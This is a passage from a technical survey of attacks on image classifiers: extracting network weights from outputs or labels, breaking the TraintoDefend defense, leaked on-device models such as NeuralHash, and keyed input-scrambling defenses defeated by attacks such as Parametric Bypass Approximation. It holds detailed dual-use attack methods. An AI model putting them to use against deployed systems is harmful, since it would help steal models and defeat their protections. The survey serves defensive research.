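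Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the experiment behind that result assumed the rest of each neuron's weights were already known, although the available method for finding them rarely worked beyond the third layer. This was partly because the method misidentified neurons in deeper layers as belonging to the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues dealt with such errors and extracted nearly all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers from the networks' raw outputs, though each layer had only eight neurons.

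A defender might respond by returning only labels, so that the attacker has no slopes to measure. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first extraction attack for this setting, but the attack still had to search over all the signs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) removed that search by using the shape of the boundary between two labels. An attacker can find a point on the boundary between "dog" and "car" by repeatedly halving the line from a dog image to a car image. The boundary is made of flat pieces and usually tilts where a neuron switches. By following a flat piece until it tilts, the attacker finds a critical point without seeing any scores, and the directions of the boundary on either side carry information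 about the neuron's weights.

This attack was also incomplete, because for trained networks the 2024 experiments found the signs with a program that had access to the model's internals, as Ito, Miura and Todo note in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). Their method measures the angle between each neuron's weights and the direction of the boundary on the neuron's two sides. This angle varies more on the side where the neuron is active, and the attacker can usually identify that side from about 50 boundary points already collected. In September 2026 they used the method to extract trained networks from labels alone. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also takes signs from the direction of the boundary and avoids the exponential search.

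| Year | Attack | Attacker sees | Network | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Carlini and colleagues | Raw outputs | 1 hidden layer of 128 neurons; 100,480 parameters | The whole network |
| 2023 | Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Raw outputs | 8 hidden layers of 256; about 1.2 million | Signs only |
| 2024 | Carlini and colleagues | Labels, plus internals when finding signs | 3 hidden layers of 256 and one of 64; 935,370 | The whole network |
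| 2025 | Liu and colleagues | Raw outputs | 8 hidden layers of 8; about 25,000 | Almost all weights |
| 2026 | Ito and colleagues | Labels | 6 hidden layers of 16; about 14,000 | All neurons except those that are almost never active |

The largest trained network fully extracted from labels alone so far had about 14,000 parameters, whereas ordinary image classifiers often have tens of millions. Ito and colleagues needed about 5 billion queries to extract a network with four hidden layers and 106 billion for one with six. At a thousand queries per second, the smaller extraction would take two months and the larger more than three years. The copies gave the same label as the originals on at least 98% of test inputs, but those inputs were random noise rather than pictures.

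When the 2023 attack appeared, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called it "much more theoretical than practical" in *Model Extraction from Neural Networks* on his blog, Schneier on Security. That still seems fair for exact extraction from a commercial service, because the attacks rely on tiny, precisely controlled changes to the input, but a service that accepts ordinary picture files receives pixel values rounded to 256 levels.

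Researchers have been quickly removing other restrictions on these attacks. Until recently, attacks on convolutional networks, the standard design for images, assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, showed that an attacker can infer it from the recovered weights. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its weights are zero everywhere else. The size of the patch gives the size of the network's filters, and the spacing between patches gives the step by which the filters move. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested, with few extra queries. In August 2026, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) still described label-only attacks on networks with max pooling, a common type,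 as an open problem, but by September Liu, Ma and colleagues were citing such an attack.

### A defense against extraction, and its failure

One countermeasure is to round the outputs, which removes the small differences that the attacker measures. An attacker can defeat this by measuring slopes over longer intervals, according to earlier work cited in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper itself attacks TraintoDefend, which Kurian and Aysu introduced in 2025 as the first defense designed specifically against this kind of extraction.

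TraintoDefend adds a training penalty that pushes selected pairs of neurons toward similar weights. The idea was that similar neurons would switch on together, so a measurement across a crease would mix their weights and the attacker couldn't separate them. Protecting the first layer would be enough, since the attack has to recover that layer before it can reach the second. In the original tests, existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

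Wu and colleagues found that the attacks were failing for a different reason. The individual measurements were fine, but the attack went wrong when it sorted them by neuron. The team checked about 1.6 million small measurements around critical points in six protected networks. At the three smallest step sizes, none crossed the creases of two first-layer neurons. Neurons with similar weights still have slightly different creases, so a short enough step crosses only one.

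The old sorting rule assigned two readings to the same neuron if enough of their weights agreed after rescaling. For images with 784 pixels, about ten matching weights were enough, however much the rest disagreed. Because the penalty had made the weights similar, the rule linked readings from different neurons, and a few wrong links can merge whole groups. In the widest network, all 64 first-layer neurons were grouped incorrectly. Wu and colleagues replaced the rule with one that fits a single scale to all the weights two readings share, measures the total disagreement, and checks that the biases agree under the same scale. Recovery of the first layer rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks.

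They tested small digit classifiers with raw outputs and went no further than the protected layer. But that layer was the obstacle, and a better sorting rule overcame it without changing how the attacker queries the model. The 48-hour result had measured how well TraintoDefend resisted one particular program, which is the kind of evidence the 2019 guide had warned against.

### When the model ships with the product

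Some companies put their classifier on the customer's device, where an attacker can inspect it. Google's Chrome browser, for example, runs part of its phishing check on the user's computer. Google concealed the classifier's features by storing them as hashes, which are hard to reverse directly but can be checked against guesses. In 2016, Bin Liang and colleagues reverse-engineered the classifier, worked out most of its scoring rules and altered real phishing pages until they passed. Google could send out new rules, but attackers would receive those too.

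Cylance sold an antivirus program that relied on a machine-learning model rather than a list of known viruses. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber studied the program and found that it strongly favored files resembling a certain video game. When they appended text from the game to malicious files, the program classified most of the files as harmless. Cylance disputed that this was a universal bypass and promised customers a corrected version within days. A company can fix one such preference quickly and still not know how many others an attacker could find in the same way.

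Apple designed NeuralHash, a network that turns a photograph into a short code, to compare users' pictures with known images of child abuse. Apple had described the method publicly, but the weights were stored in files inside its operating systems. In August 2021, a developer extracted them and published instructions for running the network elsewhere. Others soon produced a meaningless gray picture with the same code as a photograph of a dog. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final and that a second, private check on its servers would catch false matches. To replace NeuralHash, Apple would have had to send a new network to every device and recompute the code of every image in its database of known images.

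Kerckhoffs condemned the army's code dictionary because any of its many holders might lose it in battle. A model on millions of phones has the same weakness, but an attacker can get a copy simply by buying a phone.

### Undisclosed preprocessing

A service that keeps its model on a server usually doesn't disclose its preprocessing either. It may crop an image, resize it, round its pixel values or compress it before passing it to the network. Few services adopt these steps for security, but they do hinder attackers. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) found that putting a single preprocessor in front of a classifier made the best label-only attacks up to seven times less effective.

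Secret preprocessing can slow an attacker because it makes many changes to the image irrelevant. Suppose a service crops a 256 × 256 image to its central 224 × 224 pixels. About 23% of the pixels then have no effect, and an attacker who changes them wastes part of every query. Resizing can discard far more. One simple method keeps a single pixel from each neighborhood and drops the others. If it reduces an image from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 224 × 224, fewer than 5% of the original pixels affect the output. An attacker who doesn't know this spreads the perturbation over the whole image and learns slowly, from one label at a time, that most of it does nothing.

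Because the information a preprocessor discards can't affect the label, an attacker can use it to identify the preprocessor. The attacker takes an image so close to a class boundary that almost any change that reaches the classifier flips its label, then alters only what a suspected preprocessor would discard. For example, to test whether the service crops the edges, the attacker changes only the edges. If the label stays the same through several such changes, that supports the guess, and if it flips, the guess is wrong. Sitawarin and colleagues built an extraction attack that uses the service's labels to identify the preprocessor in a few hundred queries, whereas a label-only search for an adversarial example often takes thousands.

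An attacker who knows the preprocessor can work around it. For cropping and resizing, the attacker searches for a perturbation directly in the small image that the network receives, then constructs a full-sized image that the service will reduce to that small image. This avoids wasting queries on pixels that the service discards. With this knowledge, the attacks became about as effective as attacks on the network alone, so the sevenfold advantage lasted only until the attacker had made those few hundred queries.

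Resizing can even help the attacker. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes a label-only attack that jointly exploits weaknesses in the resizing step and the classifier. Most existing defenses for the resizing step were ineffective against it.

Preprocessing only partly passes the first of the two tests for a secret. A company can switch from one resizing method to another by changing a line of code, although it may have to retrain the network to keep its accuracy. But it has few alternatives to choose from. Suppose a service might use any of 5 resizing methods, 10 image sizes and 100 levels of compression. That makes 5,000 combinations, or about 12 bits of secrecy, and some are much more likely than others because most engineers use the standard settings of popular software. An attacker can test them all, so preprocessing fails the second test.

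### JPEG and PCA

Some researchers have used preprocessing as a defense, hoping that it would remove the perturbation before the image reached the classifier. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, which might include a faint perturbation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns along which a collection of images varies most. A PCA defense keeps the strongest patterns and drops the weak ones, on the theory that the weak ones contribute little to natural images but make up most of the adversarial noise.

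Rusu and colleagues tested both kinds of defense on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes, against an attacker who knew the steps and had a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on the whole image | 96.10% | 0.00% |
| PCA on blocks of the image | 96.39% | 0.00% |
| JPEG, setting 23 | 88.15% | 0.61% |
| JPEG, setting 10 | 81.17% | 2.26% |

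Standard gradient attacks broke the PCA defense. Projecting an image onto a fixed set of patterns is a linear operation, so an attacker can compute the gradient through it and build a perturbation from the patterns that the defense keeps. Adversarial noise lay in the weak patterns only for attacks that weren't designed to avoid them.

JPEG involves rounding, which blocks the gradient, so Rusu and colleagues used BPDA, which computes gradients through a smooth approximation instead. At setting 10, the strongest of these gradient attacks left the classifier with 27% robust accuracy. The Square attack, which uses no gradient, lowered that to 6%. Robust accuracy fell to 2.26% when an image counted as safe only if it survived every attack, so testing with gradient attacks alone would have overstated JPEG's robustness about twelvefold.

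Compressing more heavily, at setting 10 instead of 23, lowered clean accuracy by seven percentage points and raised robust accuracy by less than two. JPEG did somewhat better when the attack was limited by the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel, but its robust accuracy was still only about 15% at either setting.

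## Can scrambling the input with a key stop attacks?

A service that hides how it resizes or compresses images has perhaps a few thousand possible settings, and an attacker can test them all. A key gives the defender far more choices. The key is a random rule for scrambling images. The defender trains the classifier on images scrambled by this rule and scrambles every new image the same way before classifying it. The method can be public because only the rule is secret. Some of these classifiers have kept about 90% accuracy under attack in their designers' tests, but most attackers in those tests never received an answer computed with the right key.

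### Shuffling every pixel

Olga Taran, Shideh Rezaeifar and Slava Voloshynovskiy used the simplest rule, a random reordering of all the pixels, in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*. A 28 × 28 grayscale image has 784 pixels, which can be ordered in 784! ways, more than 2⁶⁴⁰⁰.

Write the reordering as a matrix $P_K$ and the network as $g$, so that the whole classifier is $f_K(x) = g(P_K x)$. The gradient that an attacker wants is then

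$$\nabla_x L(f_K(x), y) = P_K^{\top}\, \nabla_u L(g(u), y), \qquad u = P_K x.$$

The attacker needs the key both to compute the shuffled image $u$ and to assign each entry of the network's gradient to the right pixel. With a wrong key, the attacker can still compute a gradient, but it will be for a wrongly shuffled image, and the attacker will assign its entries to the wrong pixels.

The three researchers assumed an attacker who knows the design and the data and can query the system, but can't look inside it while it runs. They considered this restriction essential. Anyone who could compare images before and after the shuffling step would soon find the key, or could train a substitute for the step.

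They tested this defense on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). One attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It succeeded on at least 99.9% of the images against ordinary networks. Against networks with a secret shuffle, it produced error rates of 9–15% on digits, compared with 3% on clean digits, and 12–13% on clothing, compared with 11.5% on clean clothing images. A much simpler attack, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, caused more errors, with rates of 18% on digits and 27.5% on clothing.

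The stronger attack may have done so badly because its perturbations were too small to transfer between networks, not because of the key. The smallest possible perturbation only just crosses one network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is probably in a slightly different place. Taran's group later checked this in *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (2020) by training a second ordinary network from different starting weights. Adversarial examples made for the first network mostly failed on the second, although neither had a key. Much of the robustness in the 2018 results would probably have appeared without any shuffling.

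### Combining several keyed channels

Shuffling all the pixels also makes photographs much harder to classify. Convolutional networks detect edges and textures by sliding small filters across the image, which only works if neighboring pixels stay together. In *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019) found that shuffling raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 21% to 47%. Adding up the outputs of 25 networks, each with its own shuffle, only lowered the error rate to 39%.

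Taran and colleagues then tried a gentler way of scrambling. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, each with a positive or negative weight. A key can determine which weights have their signs flipped. Flipping signs across all the patterns hurt accuracy about as much as shuffling did, so they divided the patterns into four bands, left the coarsest alone, and flipped signs in only one of the other three at a time. For a 32 × 32 image, each band has 16 × 16 = 256 signs that can be flipped.

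Each version of the image goes to its own classifier, which Taran and colleagues trained with that version's key. Each key and its classifier form a channel. The system adds up the scores from all the channels and returns the label with the highest total. With 15 channels, the error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images was 19.2%, slightly lower than a single ordinary network's. Carlini and Wagner's attack, computed on an ordinary network, raised the error rate to between 21% and 23%.

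The 2020 paper calls this design key-based diversified aggregation and argues that an attacker can't find one perturbation that fools all the channels. That is doubtful, because transfer attacks rely on one perturbation fooling several models. The coarse band is another weakness, because no channel scrambles it. A perturbation made only of coarse patterns would reach every classifier unchanged, whatever the keys. None of the tested attacks was designed to exploit this.

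The group also attacked the system directly with the OnePixel attack, which changes one, three or five pixels by trial and error and needs no gradient. The attack raised the error rates of ordinary networks to between 35% and 80% but had almost no effect on the keyed system. However, that system also had a filter that replaced pixels standing out from their immediate neighbors with a local average. The filter uses no key and removes the kind of change this attack makes, so the result is weak evidence that the keys stop attacks. The group left open how hard it would be for an attacker to learn the scrambling or bypass it.

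### Scrambling within blocks

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, kept the shuffling but lost less accuracy. They divided the image into blocks of $M \times M$ pixels and shuffled the values only within each block, using the same order for every block.

If a 2 × 2 grayscale block has the values (200, 180, 40, 60) and the key gives the order (3, 1, 4, 2), the third value comes first, followed by the first, fourth and second, so the block becomes (40, 200, 60, 180). The same key turns a neighboring block (10, 20, 30, 50) into (30, 10, 50, 20). In a color image, the key shuffles a block's red, green and blue values together, so a red value can end up as a blue one.

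*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* added two more transformations. Bit flipping inverts half of the values in each block, replacing a brightness $v$ with $255 - v$, and the key determines which half. If the key picks the second and third values, the first block above becomes (200, 75, 215, 60). The other transformation uses FFX, an encryption method that turns a number into another number of the same format. It replaces half of the values with numbers between 0 and 999 that depend on a secret password, then rescales them.

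A 4 × 4 block in color has 16 × 3 = 48 values. The number of possible shuffles is

$$48! \approx 1.2 \times 10^{61} \approx 2^{203}.$$

For bit flipping and FFX, the key chooses 24 of the 48 values, which gives

$$\binom{48}{24} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{13} \approx 2^{45}$$

possibilities, not counting FFX's password. With 2 × 2 blocks, there are only 924 ways to choose half of the 12 values, and an attacker with the model's weights could try them all in minutes.

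Block-wise shuffling reduces accuracy less because every block stays in its place. A 224 × 224 photograph still has a 56 × 56 grid of blocks in the right arrangement, so shapes larger than a few pixels survive. The network also has to learn only one scrambling rule, which applies to every block. Kiya, Iijima and colleagues (2022) point out in *Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer* that some networks can compensate for the scrambling completely. A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches and multiplies each patch by a matrix of weights. If the patches match the blocks, reordering the rows of that matrix exactly cancels the shuffle.

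Clean accuracy falls as the shuffled blocks get larger. On CIFAR-10, it was 94.45% with 2 × 2 blocks, 91.84% with 4 × 4, 85.12% with 8 × 8 and 76.22% with 16 × 16. Shuffling the whole image reduced it to 65.16% on CIFAR-10 and 9.99% on ImageNet.

For the main gradient tests, AprilPyone and Kiya gave the attacker the algorithm and the trained weights but not the key. The attacker picked a key at random and ran projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the results for 4 × 4 blocks. "Attack success" is the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassified after the attack.

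| Transformation | Possible keys | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet clean accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.45% | 100% | 73.70% | 100% |
| Pixel shuffling | 2²⁰³ | 91.84% | 3.30% | 72.41% | 5.69% |
| Bit flipping | 2⁴⁵ | 93.41% | 4.64% | 72.63% | 6.56% |
| FFX encryption | 2⁴⁵ and a password | 92.30% | 1.96% | 72.18% | 3.77% |

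Under attack, the classifier with FFX had an accuracy of 91.48% on the full CIFAR-10 test set. A network defended by an efficient form of adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples and uses no secret, had an accuracy of 46.44%. But that network faced an attacker who knew everything about it, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

The same tests also show that a defense with more keys can be easier to attack. Against bit flipping, the attack succeeded on less than 5% of images with 4 × 4 blocks, but on 84% with 8 × 8 blocks (about 2¹⁸⁸ keys) and 99% with 16 × 16 blocks (about 2⁷⁶³ keys). With the largest blocks, a random wrong key worked almost as well as the right one. This is probably because a small filter sliding across a large block covers so many different patterns of flipped values that the network learns to handle nearly any pattern, including the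 attacker's.

### The designers' own attacks

AprilPyone and Kiya went on to test attacks aimed at the key itself. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 with 4 × 4 blocks:

| Attack | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random keys, checked on one image | 3.80% | 3.50% | 1.70% |
| Random keys, checked on a batch | 4.45% | 3.82% | 1.23% |
| Heuristic key search | 3.70% | 77.76% | 3.27% |
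| Perturbing the scrambled image, then unscrambling it | 3.87% | 78.22% | – |
| Averaging over 30 keys | 1.70% | 1.58% | 5.24% |
| Surrogate trained with another key | 5.07% | 1.49% | 6.41% |

In the first test, the attacker tried up to 20,000 random keys on a single image and stopped as soon as the model gave the right label. This search is very weak because CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, so a wrong key will often produce the right label by luck, and the search then stops with a useless key.

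The heuristic search is much better. The attacker starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if the model's accuracy on 128 images improves. The attacker tries every pair in each of ten rounds. This works if a partly correct key gives better accuracy than a wrong one, because the attacker can then improve the key piece by piece. Bit flipping has this weakness, so its 2⁴⁵ keys offered little protection.

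Shuffling withstood the search, but the search was small. A block of 48 values has 1,128 pairs, so ten rounds take about 11,000 trials and 1.4 million classifications, which is little computation for someone who has the weights. A longer search, or one that also used gradients, might do better.

The result for FFX is harder to interpret. AprilPyone and Kiya let the attacker assume any password, reasoning that the encrypted values always have three digits. But a different password produces different encrypted values, so an attacker with the wrong password could not have found a key that reproduced the defender's images.

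In the fourth attack, the attacker scrambled the image with the key that the heuristic search had found, added the perturbation, and reversed the scrambling. With FFX this obviously damaged the picture, because a slightly changed encrypted number can decrypt to a completely different brightness. AprilPyone and Kiya therefore reported no success rate for it.

The averaging attack added up the gradients for 30 guessed keys at each step. Expectation over Transformation works when the model classifies correctly under each random draw. Here the network had learned to classify images under only one key, so the attacker was averaging 30 misleading gradients. A fair version would need a separate surrogate for each key, and the paper describes no such training.

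Averaging over guesses at the secret is still a standard test for designs with a fixed secret. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector of adversarial examples that depends on a fixed string of secret bits. The paper's simulated attacker knows the rest of the system but not the string or how the defender generated it, so it draws guesses from a mixture of distributions with different proportions of ones.

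The last row of the table shows the transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a surrogate under a key of their own choosing. It hardly worked, but later tests by some of the same researchers were less favorable to the defense. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung (the AprilPyone of the earlier papers), Echizen and Kiya (2023) report that the older shuffling defense had a robust accuracy of only 10.06% on ImageNet when the attacker fine-tuned a surrogate with a guessed key. They also acknowledge that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass that defense, citing Rusu and colleagues, who tested Parametric Bypass Approximation on their own version of 4 × 4 shuffling.

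### When the model answers with the right key

AprilPyone and Kiya described two ways to use their defense. In one, the provider keeps the key and scrambles every incoming image, as might happen in a self-driving car. In the other, users send the key with each image, so someone without it gets answers computed with the wrong key they supply. Their first tests of query attacks assumed the second arrangement. Two of these attacks, SPSA and NATTACK, try many small random changes to an image and use the resulting scores to find which changes help fool the model. Against 4 × 4 shuffling, SPSA succeeded on 3.0% of images and NATTACK on 0.2%.

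In *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) then ran such attacks on a model that scrambled each query with the right key. SPSA now succeeded on 99.71% of images and NATTACK on 99.90%. The Square attack reached 98.86% with at most 2,000 queries per image. Shuffling the whole image protected the model no better. Without any defense, the success rates were between 99% and 100%, so the key made almost no difference.

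When the attacker brightens a pixel and asks for new scores, the service moves that pixel to its secret position and runs the network on the result, so the change in the scores already includes the effect of the key. By repeating this, the attacker estimates the gradient $\nabla_x L(f_K(x), y)$ for the original image, while the defender carries out both uses of $P_K$.

AprilPyone and Kiya responded with a group of nine models, each with its own key. One model uses 16 × 16 blocks and the other eight use 2 × 2 blocks. Users see the first model's scores, but a majority vote of all nine decides the final label. The three query attacks then succeeded on at most 8.9% of images. But the attacks followed the scores of one model, while their success depended largely on the votes of eight quite different models. When all nine used 2 × 2 blocks, SPSA still succeeded on 58% of images. AprilPyone and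 Kiya did not try an attack that uses only the final label, such as the Boundary Attack, which would have targeted the vote directly.

### The cost of a new key

Changing the key means retraining the network, and AprilPyone and Kiya trained their CIFAR-10 models for 200 passes through the training set. Researchers have looked for ways to change the key with less computation.

A defender can start from a network already trained on ordinary images. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) adapted a large vision transformer to a new key in about 15 hours on four high-end graphics processors. With 4 × 4 blocks, clean accuracy on ImageNet was 83.40%, compared with 85.10% for the original network. Robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 was 78.76% when the attacker used the original network as a surrogate, and 81.45% when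 the attacker used one adapted to a different key. The attacker sent no queries to the defended model.

The team also tried LoRA, which leaves the existing weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. It took 20 hours on a single processor, a third of the total computing time, and trained only 1.4 million weights instead of 86.6 million. Against examples made on the original network, the LoRA models looked just as robust, with accuracies of 78% to 79%. Against examples made on surrogates that used LoRA with another key, their accuracy fell to 51.56% with 4 × 4 blocks, 7.62% with 8 × 8 and 0.73% with 16 × 16, even though the 16 × 16 version had 768! possible keys. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that the adapted first layer doesn't fully capture the shuffle. The models also share nearly all their weights, which may be why an attack on one transfers so easily to another.

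Their earlier ImageNet defense took even less compute to adapt, because it retrained only the first and last layers of a different network, in a single pass through the training set. Clean accuracy dropped from 80.15% to about 72%, but robust accuracy was 64.74% against adversarial examples made on the original network and 70.65% against those made on a surrogate with a guessed key. When the defense picked one of five keys at random for each image, the attack's success rate rose from 8.5% of images with one surrogate to 14.8% with five. The team did not test more surrogates, although adding one takes the attacker as little compute as adding a key takes the defender.

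Kiya and colleagues found a way to change the key without any training. The owner reorders the rows of a vision transformer's first matrix to cancel the shuffle, and does so again whenever the key changes. Kiya's group designed this to protect images and models on an untrusted server, and it suits that purpose. But it can't stop adversarial examples. Because the reordering cancels the shuffle, the keyed classifier gives the same answer as the original to every image. Its accuracy is therefore unchanged, and any perturbation that fools the original network also fools the keyed one, whatever the key.

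## How can an attacker get round a key without learning it?

AprilPyone and Kiya gave their attacker the trained weights, but every attack they ran with those weights used a key that was either guessed or produced by a search. Rusu and colleagues' Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA) needs no key, only the weights and some labeled images. It broke block-wise shuffling completely but did less damage to LINAC, the team's own keyed defense.

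### Training a substitute for the secret step

Gradient attacks normally require the attacker to compute the target's output for a slightly altered image. BPDA still requires this because it runs the real defense forwards. An attacker without the key can't run a keyed step in either direction. Earlier work had reported that attacks become much weaker, or fail completely, when the attacker replaces a step in both directions. PBA also replaces the step in both directions, but first trains the replacement on the classifier's own task.

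Write the defended classifier as $g_\theta(t_K(x))$, where $t_K$ is the secret transformation and $g$ is the network behind it, with weights $\theta$. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker copies $g$ and freezes its weights.
2. In place of $t_K$, the attacker puts a new trainable network $h_\psi$, which takes a plain image and produces an output of the size that $g$ expects.
3. The attacker trains only $\psi$, on ordinary labeled images, until the frozen network classifies them correctly again.
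4. The attacker runs projected gradient descent on the combination $g_\theta(h_\psi(x))$, which has no secret parts, and sends the resulting images to the real system.

The objective in the third step is

$$\psi^* = \arg\min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(g_\theta(h_\psi(x)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker reverses the defender's training by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the transformation, rather than the other way round. The attacker never runs $t_K$, sends no queries during training and does not guess $K$. Everything the attacker learns about the key comes from the weights, which work well only on images transformed in roughly the right way.

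The substitute $h$ should be small. The objective measures only whether the labels are correct, so a large $h$ could learn to classify the images by itself and pass $g$ whatever input produces the right answer. The attack would then exploit weaknesses in $h$ that the real system may not share. Rusu and colleagues used a single layer each time, so the frozen network still did most of the classification.

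### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has two pixels and the classifier must decide whether the left or the right one is brighter. The key either keeps the pixels in order or swaps them. The defender chose to swap them and trained a linear network with the score $-2u_1 + 2u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the pixels after the secret step. A positive score means the left pixel is brighter. The attacker knows the weights, −2 and 2, but not the key.

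Suppose an image has brightnesses (0.9, 0.1) and the label "left". If the key kept the pixels in order, the score would be −1.8 + 0.2 = −1.6, which means "right". If the key swapped them, the network would receive (0.1, 0.9) and the score would be 1.6, which matches the label. An attacker can therefore tell which order the key imposed from one labeled image.

A 4 × 4 color block has far too many orders to try one by one, so PBA uses gradient descent. In the two-pixel case, let $h$ multiply the image by a 2 × 2 matrix $H$ that starts as the identity and so changes nothing. Training it on the image above and its mirror image (0.1, 0.9), labeled "right", moves it along the path

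$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1-t & t \\ t & 1-t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{score} = (4t-2)(x_1 - x_2),$$

with $t$ growing from zero. The labels come out right as soon as $t$ passes ½. At $t = 1$ the matrix is exactly the swap, but the attacker doesn't need to reach that point or stop there. For any $t$ above ½, the gradient has the same signs as the real system's gradient, so the attacker knows to darken the left pixel and brighten the right one.

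The image (0.52, 0.48) has a true score of 0.08. Changing each pixel by 8/255 in those directions lowers the score by about 0.125, which flips the label. An attacker who wrongly assumed that the key kept the order would change both pixels the other way, which would raise the score and make the correct label harder to flip.

### The break of block-wise shuffling

Rusu and colleagues trained their own CIFAR-10 classifier with 4 × 4 block-wise shuffling, and it classified 96.98% of clean test images correctly. Reordering pixels is a linear operation, so they substituted a single linear layer for the shuffling and initialized it as the identity. Such a layer has 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights when applied to one block of 48 values at a time. They trained it for 300 passes through the training set.

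The tests used two perturbation budgets. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 limits the change to each pixel value, while an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Robust accuracy fell to 0% under both. Projected gradient descent alone reduced it to 0.00% and 0.02%, respectively.

The attacker trained a substitute by gradient descent instead of guessing the key, so the 2²⁰³ possible keys made no difference. A wrong guess at a key gives little help in choosing the next one. Gradient descent computes how to adjust all the substitute's weights at once, and the substitute can pass through mixtures of different orders before reaching one that works. By contrast, AprilPyone and Kiya's heuristic search could only swap two entries of a key at a time.

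*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* argued that an attacker without the key would get no useful information from the model. PBA refutes that claim under the paper's own threat model, in which the attacker has the algorithm and the weights. The paper's separate claim that nobody can extract the key may still be true. Rusu and colleagues don't say whether their trained layer matched the key, and the attack doesn't require a match.

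Changing the key wouldn't help much if the new weights leaked too. The defender would have to train a whole classifier again, which took Rusu and colleagues 1,000 passes through the data, while the attacker would have to retrain only one small layer.

Transfer attacks had made the defense look much stronger. Under the $L_2$ budget, the shuffled classifier kept a robust accuracy of 69% against the best of them. That figure reflected how poorly the attacker's other models substituted for the target, since the classifier had no robustness once the attacker found a good substitute.

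### LINAC, a key that is harder to bypass

Rusu and colleagues' own defense, Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding (LINAC), scrambles images in a way that no linear layer can copy exactly. It fits a small neural network to each image. This network $\Phi$ takes the coordinates $p$ of a pixel and returns its red, green and blue values, and fitting adjusts its weights $\phi$ to reduce the total error

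$$\sum_{p} \big\lVert \Phi_\phi(p) - x(p) \big\rVert^2 .$$

The fitted network is called an implicit neural representation, because it stores the picture in its weights rather than as a grid of pixels.

For a 32 × 32 image, the small network has five hidden layers of 256 neurons. LINAC goes through the image's 1,024 pixels ten times in batches of 32, for a total of 320 fitting steps. It then feeds each pixel's coordinates into the network and records the 256 activations in the middle hidden layer. The main classifier therefore receives a 32 × 32 grid with 256 values at each position instead of three.

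The key is a 64-bit seed for a random number generator, which sets the small network's starting weights and the order in which it is fitted to the pixels. Both are the same for every image. Many different networks can reproduce the same picture, so if each image had its own random start, the activations for different images would not be comparable and the classifier could hardly learn from them. A shared start makes them comparable, but only for someone who knows the seed.

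The defended classifier had a clean accuracy of 93.08%. The team's random guesses at the seed had all failed. LINAC's fitting takes as much computation as running the large classifier behind it, so it roughly doubles the computation needed for each prediction.

For PBA, the team replaced this fitting with a single convolutional layer that turns three color values into 256. They trained its roughly 7,000 weights for 100 passes. With this layer in front, the frozen classifier labeled 95.35% of clean test images correctly, more than it did with the real transformation. Gradient descent then reduced the combination's robust accuracy to 0%. Any robustness must therefore come from the transformation, not the frozen network.

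The same method was less successful against the real system. The table compares it with transfer attacks. Each figure is the percentage of test images that the defended classifier still labeled correctly after every attack computed on the model or models in the first column.

| Attacker's model | LINAC, $L_\infty$ | LINAC, $L_2$ | Shuffling, $L_\infty$ | Shuffling, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.91 | 86.06 | 60.65 | 90.41 |
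| Network adversarially trained for $L_\infty$ | 54.97 | 79.42 | 30.61 | 85.29 |
| Network adversarially trained for $L_2$ | 39.20 | 71.92 | 21.17 | 69.00 |
| Ten LINAC models with other keys | 75.64 | 83.48 | – | – |
| Ten LINAC models altered to allow BPDA | 51.17 | 71.89 | – | – |
| All 23 models above | 37.04 | 68.41 | – | – |
| PBA | 35.32 | 61.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

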